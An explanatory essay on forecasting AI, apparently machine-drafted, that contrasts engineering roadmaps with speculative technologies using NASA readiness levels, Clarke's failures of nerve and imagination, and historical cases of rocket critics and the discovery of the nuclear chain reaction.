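# Engineering roadmaps and speculative technologies in forecasts of AI

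## What separates a roadmap from a speculation

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what future machines will do and when they will be available. In artificial intelligence (AI), most of the argument is about two technologies that nobody has built yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about everything a human mind can. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

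Some forecasters treat future AI advances as a continuation of engineering already under way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, did so in a long essay that advised readers to "trust the trendlines", as Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Developers had improved their models for years by training larger ones with more computing power. Aschenbrenner thought that continuing this could plausibly produce models able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that anyone could see this by extending the trend on a graph.

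Others think superintelligence belongs to fiction. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that if it is possible, many key innovations are still needed. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is milder. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he declined to call superintelligence absurd but did call it "a science-fiction term".

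### Four claims that people run together

Both sides tend to merge four claims about a technology: that the known laws of nature permit it, that someone knows how to build it, that it will arrive by a certain date, and that it deserves attention now.

Suppose a town wants a bridge over a wide strait. Steel may be strong enough for a span that long even though no engineer yet knows how to stop the wind from shaking it apart. If an engineer solves that problem, the town may still have no money, so nobody can give an opening date. Then the money comes, and the council promises a bridge in ten years. A café owner at the ferry landing whose lease ends next spring can ignore the bridge, but a neighbour about to sign a twenty-five-year lease has to consider it, and had good reason to do so even before anyone promised a date.

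The opening statements are about different things. Newport denies that anyone knows how to build superintelligence, doubts that it is possible at all, and puts it a long way off, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. Jordan objects mostly to how much attention superintelligence gets. In Jordan's view, discussing it as a science-fiction topic does no harm, but making it the main thing a society talks about does a great deal of harm. Aschenbrenner gives a date and infers from the trend that people will know how to build it. A reader could accept everything Newport thinks about know-how and still disagree with Jordan about attention, because people who may live to see a technology have reason to follow it before anyone knows how to build it.

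### Plans, trends and missing steps

A roadmap is a plan that lists the steps to a technology, measures how much progress each still needs, and usually attaches dates. For example, engineers planning a record-length bridge have a roadmap when they can list the foundations, towers, cables and deck they need, and state how far the longest existing span falls short of theirs. If nobody yet knows how to keep a span that long stable in wind, a necessary step is missing. One missing step is enough to make the whole bridge a speculative technology, however well engineers understand the rest. Calling it speculative is neither a criticism nor a forecast, since someone may find the missing step next year or never.

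Much AI forecasting relies on trend extrapolation rather than a roadmap. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future, whether or not the forecaster knows what drives it. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), recounts parts of the method's uneven history. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to human thought, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

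Cautious curves fail as well. Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, prefers S-curves, in which growth speeds up and then levels off. Modis fitted one to internet adoption in the early 2000s and got a ceiling of about 72 percent, but use in the United States has since passed 90 percent. Modis had offered the figure as notional, but the problem is general. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so forecasters can seldom tell from the data alone where growth will slow. Knowing the cause helps, because a forecaster who knows how much coal is in the ground, or who is still offline and why, can use more than the shape of the curve.

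### NASA's readiness levels

Engineers have long needed a way to tell mature technologies from unproven ones, if only to protect their budgets. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, the US Congress's auditors, attributes delays and cost increases in government programs to technologies that were less mature than recommended. The best-known scale of maturity comes from NASA. According to a NASA history, the researcher Stan Sadin conceived it in 1974 with seven levels, and the agency adopted nine in the 1990s. The levels below are paraphrased from NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

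| Level | What exists |
|---|---|
| 1 | Published research on the underlying principles |
| 2 | A described application, with no experimental proof or detailed analysis behind it |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory proof of concept for the critical function |
| 4 | Rough components that work in the laboratory |
| 5 | Better components that work in a simulated operating environment |
| 6 | A high-fidelity prototype that works under critical operating conditions |
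| 7 | A system prototype that works in the actual operating environment |
| 8 | The finished system, after it has passed its qualification tests |
| 9 | The finished system, after a successful mission |

NASA's own word for the application at level 2 is "speculative".

Under NASA's guidance on technology assessment, a whole system rates only as high as its lowest-rated element. One part at level 2 therefore puts the whole system at level 2, much as a missing step holds back a roadmap. Mature parts that nobody has combined before also rate lower as a unit, and engineers have to judge how much lower. Even a flight-proven system drops back to level 5, at least at first, when its design or operating environment changes.

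A readiness level records what engineers have demonstrated so far. It does not measure how hard the next level will be to reach, so one technology at level 3 could be two years from use and another fifty. NASA therefore pairs it with a separate assessment of the "advancement degree of difficulty".

The scale also requires an agreed list of parts, which AI forecasters lack. Someone who expects today's methods to reach AGI when enlarged would rate nearly every part as mature and call the remaining work scale and integration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a different view from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. He thinks that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, have no adequate model of the world and cannot plan. On his view, AGI needs at least one part that would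 rate near the bottom of the scale. Both raters could follow NASA's rules correctly and still give AGI ratings many levels apart.

### Two ways to be wrong about the impossible

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected confident statements that something could not be done, and in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) he sorted the mistakes into two kinds. One is a failure of nerve, which occurs when forecasters have all the relevant facts but refuse to accept the conclusion. *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (Fabius Maximus, 2017) reprints his chapter on it. Clarke's example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practical flying machine, even though George Cayley, Octave Chanute and others had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. When the Wright brothers flew, Newcomb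 conceded that flying machines might be marginally possible but ruled out one that could lift a passenger as well as a pilot.

A failure of imagination occurs when a forecaster makes no allowance for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's example, in the chapter on which Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) is based, is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemistry of the stars. The spectroscope later made this possible by revealing chemical composition from light. Clarke does not blame Comte, since nobody could have imagined the device.

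Failures of nerve and failures of imagination look alike in hindsight, but they are very different to anyone judging a forecast at the time. A reader in 1900 could have caught Newcomb's mistake in a good library, but no reader in 1835 could have caught Comte's. So people who accuse an AI sceptic of failed nerve should be able to list the published facts that the sceptic is ignoring. The accusation of failed imagination is worth very little because it needs no such list, and anyone can make it against any sceptic, including one who doubts perpetual motion.

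Clarke's collection is biased because it leaves out the pessimists who were right. Clarke also concluded from it that whatever is theoretically possible will be achieved "if it is desired greatly enough", which conflates possibility with achievement. Nobody can test that condition, since a believer can always say that people didn't want an unbuilt machine enough. In a magazine article from about 1970, Clarke wrote that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001.

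Clarke's account of the mathematician Charles Babbage shows that a machine can be sound in principle long before anyone can build it. Babbage worked out the principles of automatic computing in the early nineteenth century and won government grants of £17,000 to build a machine, but no workshop of the time could cut gears precisely enough. A biographer later wrote that the engine would forever remain "a theoretical possibility". Electronic computers showed that the principles worked in the 1940s, about a century after Babbage's funding ran out.

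### Five questions

The technologies in the following cases differ too much for NASA's scale to fit them all, so each case ends with the same five questions. These questions are this report's own way of sorting the technologies. They are not an established method in the literature, and they do not produce a score.

1. Does known law permit it?
2. Does nature contain an example?
3. Has anyone named the steps?
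4. Does the tracked measure follow the capability?
5. Is someone paying for the work?

Known physical law can rule out a technology, provided that the law is well established and the calculation describes the machine people mean to build. Newcomb's supposed demonstration failed because he did not understand aerodynamics. Showing that physics allows a technology is not enough to forecast it, since physics allows many things that nobody will ever build. Exploratory engineering, the study of what future tools could make under known physics, deliberately leaves out timing. Critics who liken superintelligence to a warp drive or teleportation are often making a claim about whether physics allows it, whether or not they mean to.

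A natural example can serve as an existence proof, which shows that something is possible but not how to build it. For AGI, the usual example is the human brain. Idle Words' talk *Superintelligence* (2016) gives the existence of thinking minds as the first premise of the argument it criticises. Some philosophers resist the inference from brains to AGI. John Searle, as Fisher and Severini summarise his position, held that intelligence may depend on something specific to biology, in which case brains would not show that a machine could be intelligent. Even if the inference holds, the human brain does not show how to build AGI, just as Newcomb could watch birds all his life without learning how to build an aeroplane. Nor does it show that anything more intelligent than a human is possible. The lack of a natural example shows even less, since people built steam locomotives without one.

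When a plan names its steps, outsiders can check them one by one and notice when the plan slips. The list may still be incomplete, because planners can omit a step they don't know they need. If nobody can name the steps, any forecast date has to rest on a trend or a hunch.

For AI, the hardest of the five questions to answer is whether the tracked measure follows the capability. Forecasters want to know about something broad but measure what they can, often test scores. Sarma and colleagues report that on one widely used test, covering 57 academic subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, after which leading models bunched together in the high 80s and the test could barely separate them. Some of the rise may reflect exposure to the questions during training. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 could supply the missing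 text 57 percent of the time. A trend in a measure that follows the capability can support a forecast for as long as the trend lasts. Otherwise, the capability may be lower than the score suggests, or may still be improving after the score has reached its ceiling.

Funding gets technologies attempted and can make them arrive sooner. By 2025 Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were together spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, according to Sarma and colleagues, while Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received roughly $500 million over a decade. Spending on that scale is weaker evidence about what is achievable, because the companies that spend the most also publish the boldest forecasts, and each may be spending mainly from fear that a rival will get there first. Babbage, for example, had money but lacked the gears he needed. A lack of funding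 can explain why a sound design goes unbuilt, but it has no bearing on whether the design is sound.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

All of this assumes that facts can help resolve the dispute, but Fisher and Severini doubt that they can help much. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", each with a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics are willing to forecast decades ahead but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics think such forecasts have little meaning or use.

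On this account, the camps disagree less about the technology than about how technology changes. They differ on whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and would be recognised, over what span of history a forecaster may draw a trend, and whether innovations will outrun, keep pace with or fall behind the bottlenecks that hold them up. Fisher and Severini consider none of these questions open to scientific proof, and they place the heavier burden on transformationalists, who need a favourable answer to all of them. They also do not accept expert surveys as a neutral way to settle the dispute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book on superintelligence relied on polls in which about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run.

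The argument works best against grand theories, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which starts at the Big Bang. It is weaker against forecasts of what the next few generations of models will do. It also seems to overstate the burden of proof, since AGI requires only enough growth to reach a fixed target, not endless exponential growth. An S-curve that levels off above the target would be enough. Skeptics who say that AGI is not coming also need to identify a missing step or give a reason for the trend to stop.

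Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND in early 2026, are more hopeful about evidence. (Language models drafted most of their review, and the researchers directed and checked it.) They begin by clearing away disagreements that are only about words, separating when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in ordinary products and when it affects society. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

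The most basic remaining disagreement is whether present methods will reach AGI if developers simply supply more computing power and data. The reviewers think training runs costing $10 billion or more will be informative, provided someone checks whether the gains carry over to tasks unlike those in the training data. People also disagree about how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. The measure to watch is the share of AI research that AI performs, but AI companies keep the best figures private, and a rising share might only be what it takes to maintain the current pace.

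The remaining disagreement is over how quickly AGI would change the economy, and Sarma and colleagues expect incremental evidence to do little to settle it. People have adopted AI products unusually fast, but the national statistics the researchers reviewed showed little effect. Those who expect rapid change and those who expect slow change can each explain both facts. The disagreement may not be resolved until AI systems are far more capable than those of early 2026.

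The review comes close to Fisher and Severini's position when it concedes that the field may still lack shared standards for what counts as evidence. It nonetheless ranks the available signals by how consistent and independent they are. Growth in computing power, capital investment and the general shift of forecasts toward earlier dates all rate high. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power, rate medium because they may stop holding if methods change. Predictions of a particular year rate low because no forecaster has a track record of predicting AGI, which has not yet arrived.

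## Moon rockets, 1903 to 1969: calculations that ruled out the possible

In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers first flew, Simon Newcomb published his fullest case against flying machines. The version in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* starts from sound geometry. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area only by four, so a larger copy has more weight for each unit of wing. Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would fly first, and in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) he expected it to carry "nothing heavier than an insect". But the rule applies only to scaled copies of the same design. Newcomb accepted this when Alexander Graham Bell pointed it out, yet kept reasoning as if inventors had to enlarge a small model. He also assumed that a pilot who slowed down to land would fall, because only speed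 holds an aeroplane up. Glider pilots had been landing safely since the 1890s by slowing down only when they were close to the ground.

Critics of Moon rockets made similar mistakes, with more physics.

### Bickerton's energy argument

In 1926 Alexander Bickerton, a New Zealand astronomer and popular science writer, dismissed "this foolish idea of shooting at the moon" as "basically impossible". Clarke quotes the passage in the chapter reprinted by Fabius Maximus, and daviddarling.info, a reference site, gives nearly identical wording. To leave the Earth for good, an object has to reach about 11.2 kilometres per second, or seven miles per second in Bickerton's units. Its kinetic energy per kilogram, half the square of its speed, is then about 63 megajoules. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive Bickerton could name, releases about 6 megajoules per kilogram, only a tenth of what it would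 need to escape the Earth even with nothing to carry.

Both numbers are right, but Bickerton wrongly assumes that the explosive has to make the trip. A rocket can burn its fuel close to the Earth and leave the exhaust behind, so only the payload needs the full 63 megajoules per kilogram, and ten kilograms of nitroglycerine contain enough energy for one kilogram of payload. Clarke adds that explosive violence is the wrong criterion for choosing a fuel, since kerosene burned with liquid oxygen gives more energy for its weight than nitroglycerine. The editor of Fabius Maximus thinks Bickerton had a giant cannon in mind, whereas Clarke assumes a rocket. His argument would still fail, because a cannon also leaves its powder behind.

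### The rocket equation

Ten to one is the least that the energy allows. A real rocket needs more, because the exhaust carries off some of the energy, and the conservation of momentum fixes how much more. Suppose a rocket of mass m throws a small mass of gas, dm, backwards at a speed vₑ relative to itself. The rocket gains as much forward momentum as the gas gains backwards, so

m dv = vₑ dm

Each puff of gas therefore adds speed in proportion to the share of the rocket's current mass that it carries away. The last kilogram of fuel adds far more speed than the first, because there is less rocket left to push. Adding up all the puffs, from the loaded mass m₀ down to the empty mass m₁, gives the rocket equation:

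Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the total gain in speed and ln is the natural logarithm. A rocket's speed increases by the speed of its exhaust each time its mass falls to about 37 percent of what it was, so with enough fuel it can travel much faster than its exhaust. The table shows the ratio of loaded to empty mass needed to reach 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance and the fuel used to overcome gravity during the climb.

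| Exhaust speed | Example | Mass ratio | Share left for tanks, engines and payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km/s | Solid powder | about 270 | 0.4% |
| 3.5 km/s | Nitroglycerine, if all its energy went into the exhaust | about 24 | 4% |
| 4.4 km/s | Liquid hydrogen and oxygen | about 13 | 8% |

Because the relation is exponential, slightly more than doubling the exhaust speed cuts the ratio from 270 to 13. A ratio of 270 requires a rocket that is 99.6 percent fuel, which nobody could build. Even the 92 percent required at a ratio of 13 is too much if the tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as the fuel, a reasonable round figure. A 100-ton rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen would have to finish at 7.8 tons, but its empty tanks and engines alone would weigh 9.2 tons.

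Engineers get round this by staging, which means dropping empty tanks on the way up. If the first stage supplies half the speed, the 100-ton rocket burns down to 28 tons and then sheds 7.2 tons of empty tanks and engines. The remaining 20.8 tons form a second rocket, which supplies the other half of the speed and delivers a payload of 4.3 tons. A single stage with the same fuel and quality of construction could not lift even its own shell to escape speed. The American physicist Robert Goddard had patented staged rockets in 1914, twelve years before Bickerton wrote. *Liquid-propellant Rocket Development* (Goddard, 1936) describes the scheme as a series of rockets of decreasing size, each of which fires when the one below it is empty.

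### Campbell's million tons

The Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell took rockets more seriously than Bickerton had, but his estimate was worse. In the *Philosophical Magazine* of January 1941, he calculated over several pages that a trip to the Moon and back would require a million tons at take-off for each pound of payload. In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke called Campbell's mathematics impeccable but put the correct figure, for the fuels and technology of 1962, at very roughly one ton per pound.

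Campbell went wrong by assuming a path that wasted energy and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel near the ground, working against gravity. Clarke compared this to calculating a car's performance with the brakes on.

A slow climb wastes much of a rocket's fuel even on a good path. If the rocket's thrust only equals its weight, it hovers until its tanks are empty and then falls. If it climbs straight up with thrust at twice its weight, gravity cancels half the speed that the fuel could have given it. To reach 11.2 kilometres per second, it then needs enough fuel for 22.4, which raises the mass ratio from 13 to about 160 with hydrogen and oxygen.

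A competent person can be wrong by a factor of a million because a rocket's launch weight grows exponentially with the total change in speed its flight plan requires. Ignoring the weight of the structure, a flight that requires a total change in speed of 7.6 times the exhaust speed needs a ton at launch per pound of payload, and one that requires 21.4 times the exhaust speed needs a million tons per pound. A flight plan that requires about 2.8 times the change in speed therefore accounts for the whole difference.

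Better figures had already appeared in the newspapers. *Rocket Ship Plans* (1938), a report from Perth, described a British plan for a three-stage ship of 5,000 tons that would burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen and carry a 20-ton cabin. At Campbell's rate, the same cabin would have needed a ship of about 45 billion tons. Apollo's Saturn V weighed about 3,000 tons at launch and the capsule that came home weighed about five, so each pound returned took roughly a third of a ton of rocket. Some of that saving came from a new plan, in which the astronauts left the capsule and the fuel for the journey home in orbit around the Moon and took only a light lander down to the surface.

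### Critics who did not calculate

Other objections contained no arithmetic. *A Severe Stain on Credulity* (1920), an unsigned New York Times editorial, accepted that Goddard's rocket could explore the upper atmosphere but denied that its charges could push it once it had left the air. The editorial said that a rocket needs "something better than a vacuum against which to react" and that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools".

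Unlike Bickerton and Campbell, the editorial writer got the physics itself wrong. A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, and surrounding air only hinders the gas on its way out. Goddard had tested this, and in a reply to critics, *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (1921), he reported that the reaction was greater at one fifteen-hundredth of normal air pressure than in ordinary air. On 17 July 1969, with Apollo 11 on its way to the Moon, the newspaper printed a correction that ends "The Times regrets the error." Gizmodo's *The Greatest Newspaper Correction Ever Written* reproduces it.

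In his reply, Goddard also answered a critic named Morrell, who had argued in a London paper that friction with the air would burn up the rocket. That would happen if the rocket went through the lower atmosphere at full speed, but nobody was proposing such a flight. In Goddard's plan the rocket stayed below 2,000 feet per second for the first twenty miles and reached 6.4 miles per second only above 700 miles, where there is almost no air.

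In 1936 the astronomer Richard Woolley reviewed a book on space travel for *Nature*. Its author had reminded readers that experts once thought aeroplanes impossible too, and Woolley replied that such an analogy "may be misleading". This was fair, because the success of aeroplanes is no evidence about rockets, and people can cite it in favour of any scheme. But Woolley also dismissed space flight as "essentially impracticable", and to establish that he would have had to fault the rocket pioneers' calculations. In 1956, by then Astronomer Royal, he called space travel "utter bilge", a year before the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

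In December 1945, senators asked Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific work during the Second World War, about rockets that could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a city. As Clarke quotes the testimony, Bush called such a weapon "impossible for many years", doubted that anyone in the world knew how to build one, and said, "I think we can leave that out of our thinking."

Bush was probably right about know-how. He was not far off on the date either, since Soviet engineers first flew a missile of that range in August 1957, nearly twelve years later. But he wrongly inferred that the subject deserved no attention. Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell had correctly calculated that May that a long-range rocket had to be more than 90 percent fuel, and the bomb weighed five tons. Clarke thought anyone who knew both facts could have worked out that the rocket would weigh about 200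 tons. Germany's V-2, the largest rocket flown by then, weighed 14 tons. According to Clarke, the Pentagon virtually abandoned long-range rockets for almost five years, while the Soviet Union built the 200-ton rocket and later used it to reach space first.

### What the pioneers had established

Most of the answers to these critics were already in print when the critics wrote. In *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903), the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovskiy derived the rocket equation from conservation of momentum, proposed liquid hydrogen and oxygen as propellants, and calculated how much fuel a ship would need to reach orbit or escape the Earth. He also showed that a rocket whose thrust only equals its weight wastes all its fuel, which is the extreme form of Campbell's mistake.

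Few people outside Russia could read that paper, but the Smithsonian Institution published Goddard's *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* in 1919. *The Rocket into Planetary Space*, published in 1923 by the German-speaking physicist Hermann Oberth, opens by claiming that the science and technology of the day were enough to build machines that could climb above the atmosphere, and that refined versions could go fast enough not to fall back. Goddard and Oberth worked almost entirely without outside influence, according to a history from the Federation of American Scientists. Their agreement was therefore good evidence that the theory was sound.

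Tsiolkovskiy's calculation was weaker evidence about the engineering. He assumed that nearly all the heat of burning hydrogen would turn into motion, which gave an exhaust speed of 5.7 kilometres per second. Real engines reach about 4.4. To escape the Earth, a ship needs to start at about seven times its empty weight at the higher speed and about thirteen times at the lower. Tsiolkovskiy also hoped that chemists might one day get vastly more energy from new, lighter elements, or even from the ether, a nonexistent substance that physicists then thought filled space. None of this overturned his main result, because the case for rockets also held at the lower exhaust speed. He acknowledged that his work was incomplete, and guessed that a full solution would take "a thousand times more work" than he had done.

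According to Winter (1983), the British rocket engineer A. V. Cleaver reckoned that by 1900 people had about 90 percent of the science they needed to reach the Moon, but not the engineering. Eric Drexler, who devised the method of exploratory engineering, uses the same history as an example in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*. He points out that nobody in the early twentieth century could make large aerospace vehicles, but engineers could already estimate the strength and weight of a well-made aluminium structure. Those estimates were enough to show that staged chemical rockets could reach orbit, but not when they would.

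### Ruling out a design and ruling out a goal

Newcomb, Bickerton and Campbell all calculated correctly, but each assumed that the limits of one design or flight plan applied to every way of reaching the goal. Their mistake is easy to repeat with AI, for instance by showing that one kind of system cannot do a task and concluding that no system can.

Such calculations also ruled out ideas that were unworkable. Tsiolkovskiy used the same methods to reject the Moon cannon, which Jules Verne had made the best-known proposal of the time. A gun as tall as the Eiffel Tower, firing a shell to a height of only 300 kilometres, would press everything inside the shell down with about a thousand times its normal weight. No passenger and hardly any instrument could survive that. Tsiolkovskiy also calculated that, unless it was enormous, a balloon carrying one kilogram to 27 kilometres would need a skin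 five times lighter than cigarette paper, and that no balloon could rise beyond the atmosphere. Newcomb, in the same essay where he ruled out aeroplanes, warned inventors against making a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin hollow shell. No known material could withstand the pressure outside, and nobody has flown such a balloon since.

The sound arguments show only that a particular machine will not work. An argument against the goal itself has to start from something that every possible design shares. Bickerton had one such fact, which is that any machine sending a kilogram away from the Earth must give it 63 megajoules, whatever the fuel or flight plan. A payload that needs ten times its weight in explosive is expensive to launch, but possible. Bickerton concluded that the trip was impossible only because he assumed that the explosive must also supply the energy for its own escape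 from the Earth.

Like Newcomb's readers, Bickerton's readers in 1926 and Campbell's in 1941 could have caught the mistake by using a good library. Neither man had answered Goddard's paper, which Clarke says was already a classic by 1941.

### The five questions in 1926

Goddard flew the first liquid-fuel rocket in the same year that Bickerton wrote. By then, three people had separately shown that the known laws of physics permitted a Moon rocket. No known animal leaves its planet, but the lack of a natural example turned out not to matter. Newcomb, by contrast, could see birds flying and still denied that this showed people could fly.

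Engineers could name most of the steps: liquid propellants, a light engine that would not burn through, automatic steering and staging. Goddard spent the next decade on the engine and the steering. But the list left out digital computers, which Apollo relied on for navigation and which nobody had yet built in 1926.

Exhaust speed and mass ratio were good measures of progress, because the rocket equation relates them exactly to a rocket's final speed. The astronomer Fred Hoyle later told newspaper readers, in *Exploring the Solar System*, that exhaust speed was the "one overwhelming factor" in a rocket's performance. Goddard's tests of the early 1930s gave an estimate of just over 5,000 feet per second, or about 1.5 kilometres per second. At that speed a rocket would need a mass ratio of about 1,500 to escape the Earth, so anyone could calculate how far the engines had to improve. Altitude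 was a much poorer measure. Goddard's first liquid-fuel rocket weighed ten pounds and rose 41 feet, which showed almost nothing about whether a rocket could reach the Moon.

Goddard complained in 1921 that a lack of financial support was slowing the work, and in 1932 the Depression interrupted his flights in New Mexico. Calculations about rockets could not have predicted the large sums that came later for other reasons, first from the German army for the V-2 and then from two governments that wanted missiles and prestige.

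The theory also could not predict the cost. The rocket in *Rocket Ship Plans* was within a factor of two of the Saturn V's weight, but its estimated cost was £20 million, then about $100 million. Postwar enthusiasts estimated $4 billion, according to *Time*. The whole Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, including years of development and testing as well as the ships. The pioneers could use the rocket equation to calculate how much fuel they would need, but fuel was cheap. Clarke (1969) noted that kerosene and liquid oxygen cost a few cents a pound and that the expensive items were precision-shaped metal and electronics.

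## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1942: a missing step found

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed atomic power in a speech to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. He reviewed a quarter of a century's work on turning one element into another and warned those who hoped to get power from it that "such expectations are the merest moonshine", according to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*. Two days later, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Stratford Evening Post, reported the news under the words "Scientists' hopes blasted". Most of the rocket critics could have found their mistakes by reading published work, but Rutherford could not have, because nobody yet knew the fact that would prove him wrong.

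The hopes were respectable. In 1921 the physicist O. W. Richardson had told the same association that atomic energy would provide an "illimitable supply of power" if people could intensify and control it, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Energy in the Atom* (1921). Physicists knew the energy was there because radium gave off heat year after year, but they had no way to release it on demand.

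### Why bombardment could not pay

In 1933 physicists split nuclei by firing particles at them. At the Leicester meeting, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described a machine that accelerated protons through up to 700,000 volts and split lithium nuclei in two. Each split releases about 17 million electronvolts, far more energy than the proton brings in. (An electronvolt is the energy a proton gains in crossing one volt.)

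But protons very rarely hit a nucleus, because it is tiny compared with its atom, its positive charge repels them, and most of them lose their energy to the target's electrons. In Cockcroft and Walton's first experiments, in 1932, only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus at 250,000 volts. A billion protons at that voltage carry 250 trillion electronvolts, so the experimenters put in roughly 15 million times as much energy as they got out. A stronger beam would not have helped, since twice as many splits needed twice as many protons. Rutherford was right about this method, and no power station has used it.

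Rutherford also spoke about the neutron, a particle with no electric charge that James Chadwick had discovered the year before. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, and *Nature*'s reporter expected neutrons to become "a very powerful weapon of research". But physicists had to make neutrons by bombardment too, which was just as inefficient, so neutrons could be a source of power only if the reactions they caused released more neutrons.

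### One neutron in, two neutrons out

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. Szilard (1968) wrote in *Reminiscences* that it occurred to him as he crossed Southampton Row that if some element split on absorbing one neutron and gave off two, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He did not know which element that might be, or how to look for it.

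Physicists describe a chain reaction by its multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons from each split that go on to cause another split. If each split releases ν neutrons and each of those has a probability p of splitting another nucleus, then

k = νp

Some neutrons escape through the surface, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. This is why k stays below 1 until the lump reaches a critical mass.

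When k is below 1 the reaction dies out. One initial split leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) splits, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At exactly 1 the reaction continues at a steady rate, as in a reactor, and above 1 it grows.

Suppose k is 2. One split leads to two, then four, then eight, and after 80 doublings there are

2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

splits in a single generation. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so that generation releases about 3.9 × 10¹³ joules. This equals about 9,000 tons of TNT and uses up less than half a kilogram of uranium. The earlier generations together release as much again. In a bomb each generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 80 take less than a millionth of a second. The total of about 18,000 tons is somewhat more than the Hiroshima bomb's 13,000 or so, the figure given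 by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

The cost of making neutrons no longer matters, because one is enough to start the reaction.

### Five years among the wrong elements

Szilard filed the first of several British patent applications on 12 March 1934. In it he described how a chain reaction would behave and introduced the idea of a critical size. He had read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he did not want the patent to become public. He could keep it secret only by giving it to the government, so he assigned it to the Admiralty.

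Szilard's first candidate was beryllium. According to the published masses, a beryllium nucleus was heavy enough to break into two helium nuclei and a neutron, and he thought a passing neutron might trigger this. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium turned out to be stable. His patent application also named uranium and thorium as elements that could break up. This was nearly five years before the discovery of uranium fission, but he had no good reason to prefer uranium to the other candidates.

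Szilard then proposed to hire someone to test all 92 elements, and thought £2,000 would pay for it. Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and Zionist leader, tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though he might in Russia.

The search for the missing reaction might have worked, because physicists produced it in their laboratories for four years before anyone recognised it. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934. As Ord recounts, they split nuclei without realising it, thinking they were making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that same year that the nuclei were breaking apart, but she offered no proof and few people took notice.

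By 1938 Szilard was in the United States and had moved on to indium, which also failed. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That month in Berlin, the chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium nuclei break into two large pieces when they absorb neutrons, a process now called fission. Szilard heard the news in January and sent a telegram to reinstate the patent.

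### From fission to the Chicago reactor

Szilard saw at once that the pieces would have too many neutrons. A nucleus of uranium-235 that has absorbed a neutron contains 144 of them. If it splits into barium and krypton, the heaviest stable forms of those elements hold only 82 and 50, which leaves a surplus of 12. The pieces can shed this surplus by emitting neutrons or by turning neutrons into protons, so physicists had to measure how many neutrons were emitted.

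In the six years before fission was discovered, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction. According to Ord, three more people did so independently within about a week of the news.

Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend and rented a gram of radium. Radium inside a block of beryllium produces slow neutrons, so any fast neutrons coming from a piece of uranium beside it had to come from fission. On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected fast neutrons in one afternoon. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published the same finding on 18 March, and on 22 April published a count of neutrons per fission high enough for a chain reaction.

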